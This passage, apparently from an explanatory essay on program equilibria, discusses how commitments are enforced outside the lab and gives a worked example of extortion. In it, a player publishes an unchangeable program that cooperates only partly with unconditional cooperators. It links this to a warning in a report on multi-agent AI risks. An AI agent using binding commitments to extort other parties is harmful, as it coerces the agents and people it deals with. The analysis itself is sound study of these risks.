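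Outside the laboratory, somebody has to enforce these arrangements. The experimenters' software tracked each player's actions and moved the payoffs automatically, but in the example game, B's choice is hidden. A mediator could avoid this problem by rolling on B's behalf, though A would then have to trust the mediator to follow its published plan.

Tennenholtz's theorem also allows for the extortion that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warned about. Suppose player 1 publishes a program that it can no longer change, which cooperates 60 per cent of the time with a partner that always cooperates and defects against any other. Player 2 averages 1.2 if it always cooperates and gets at most 1 otherwise, so it cooperates, and player 1 averages 2.4. If both players publish programs like this before reading the other's, both programs defect, because neither always cooperates, and each player gets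 1.
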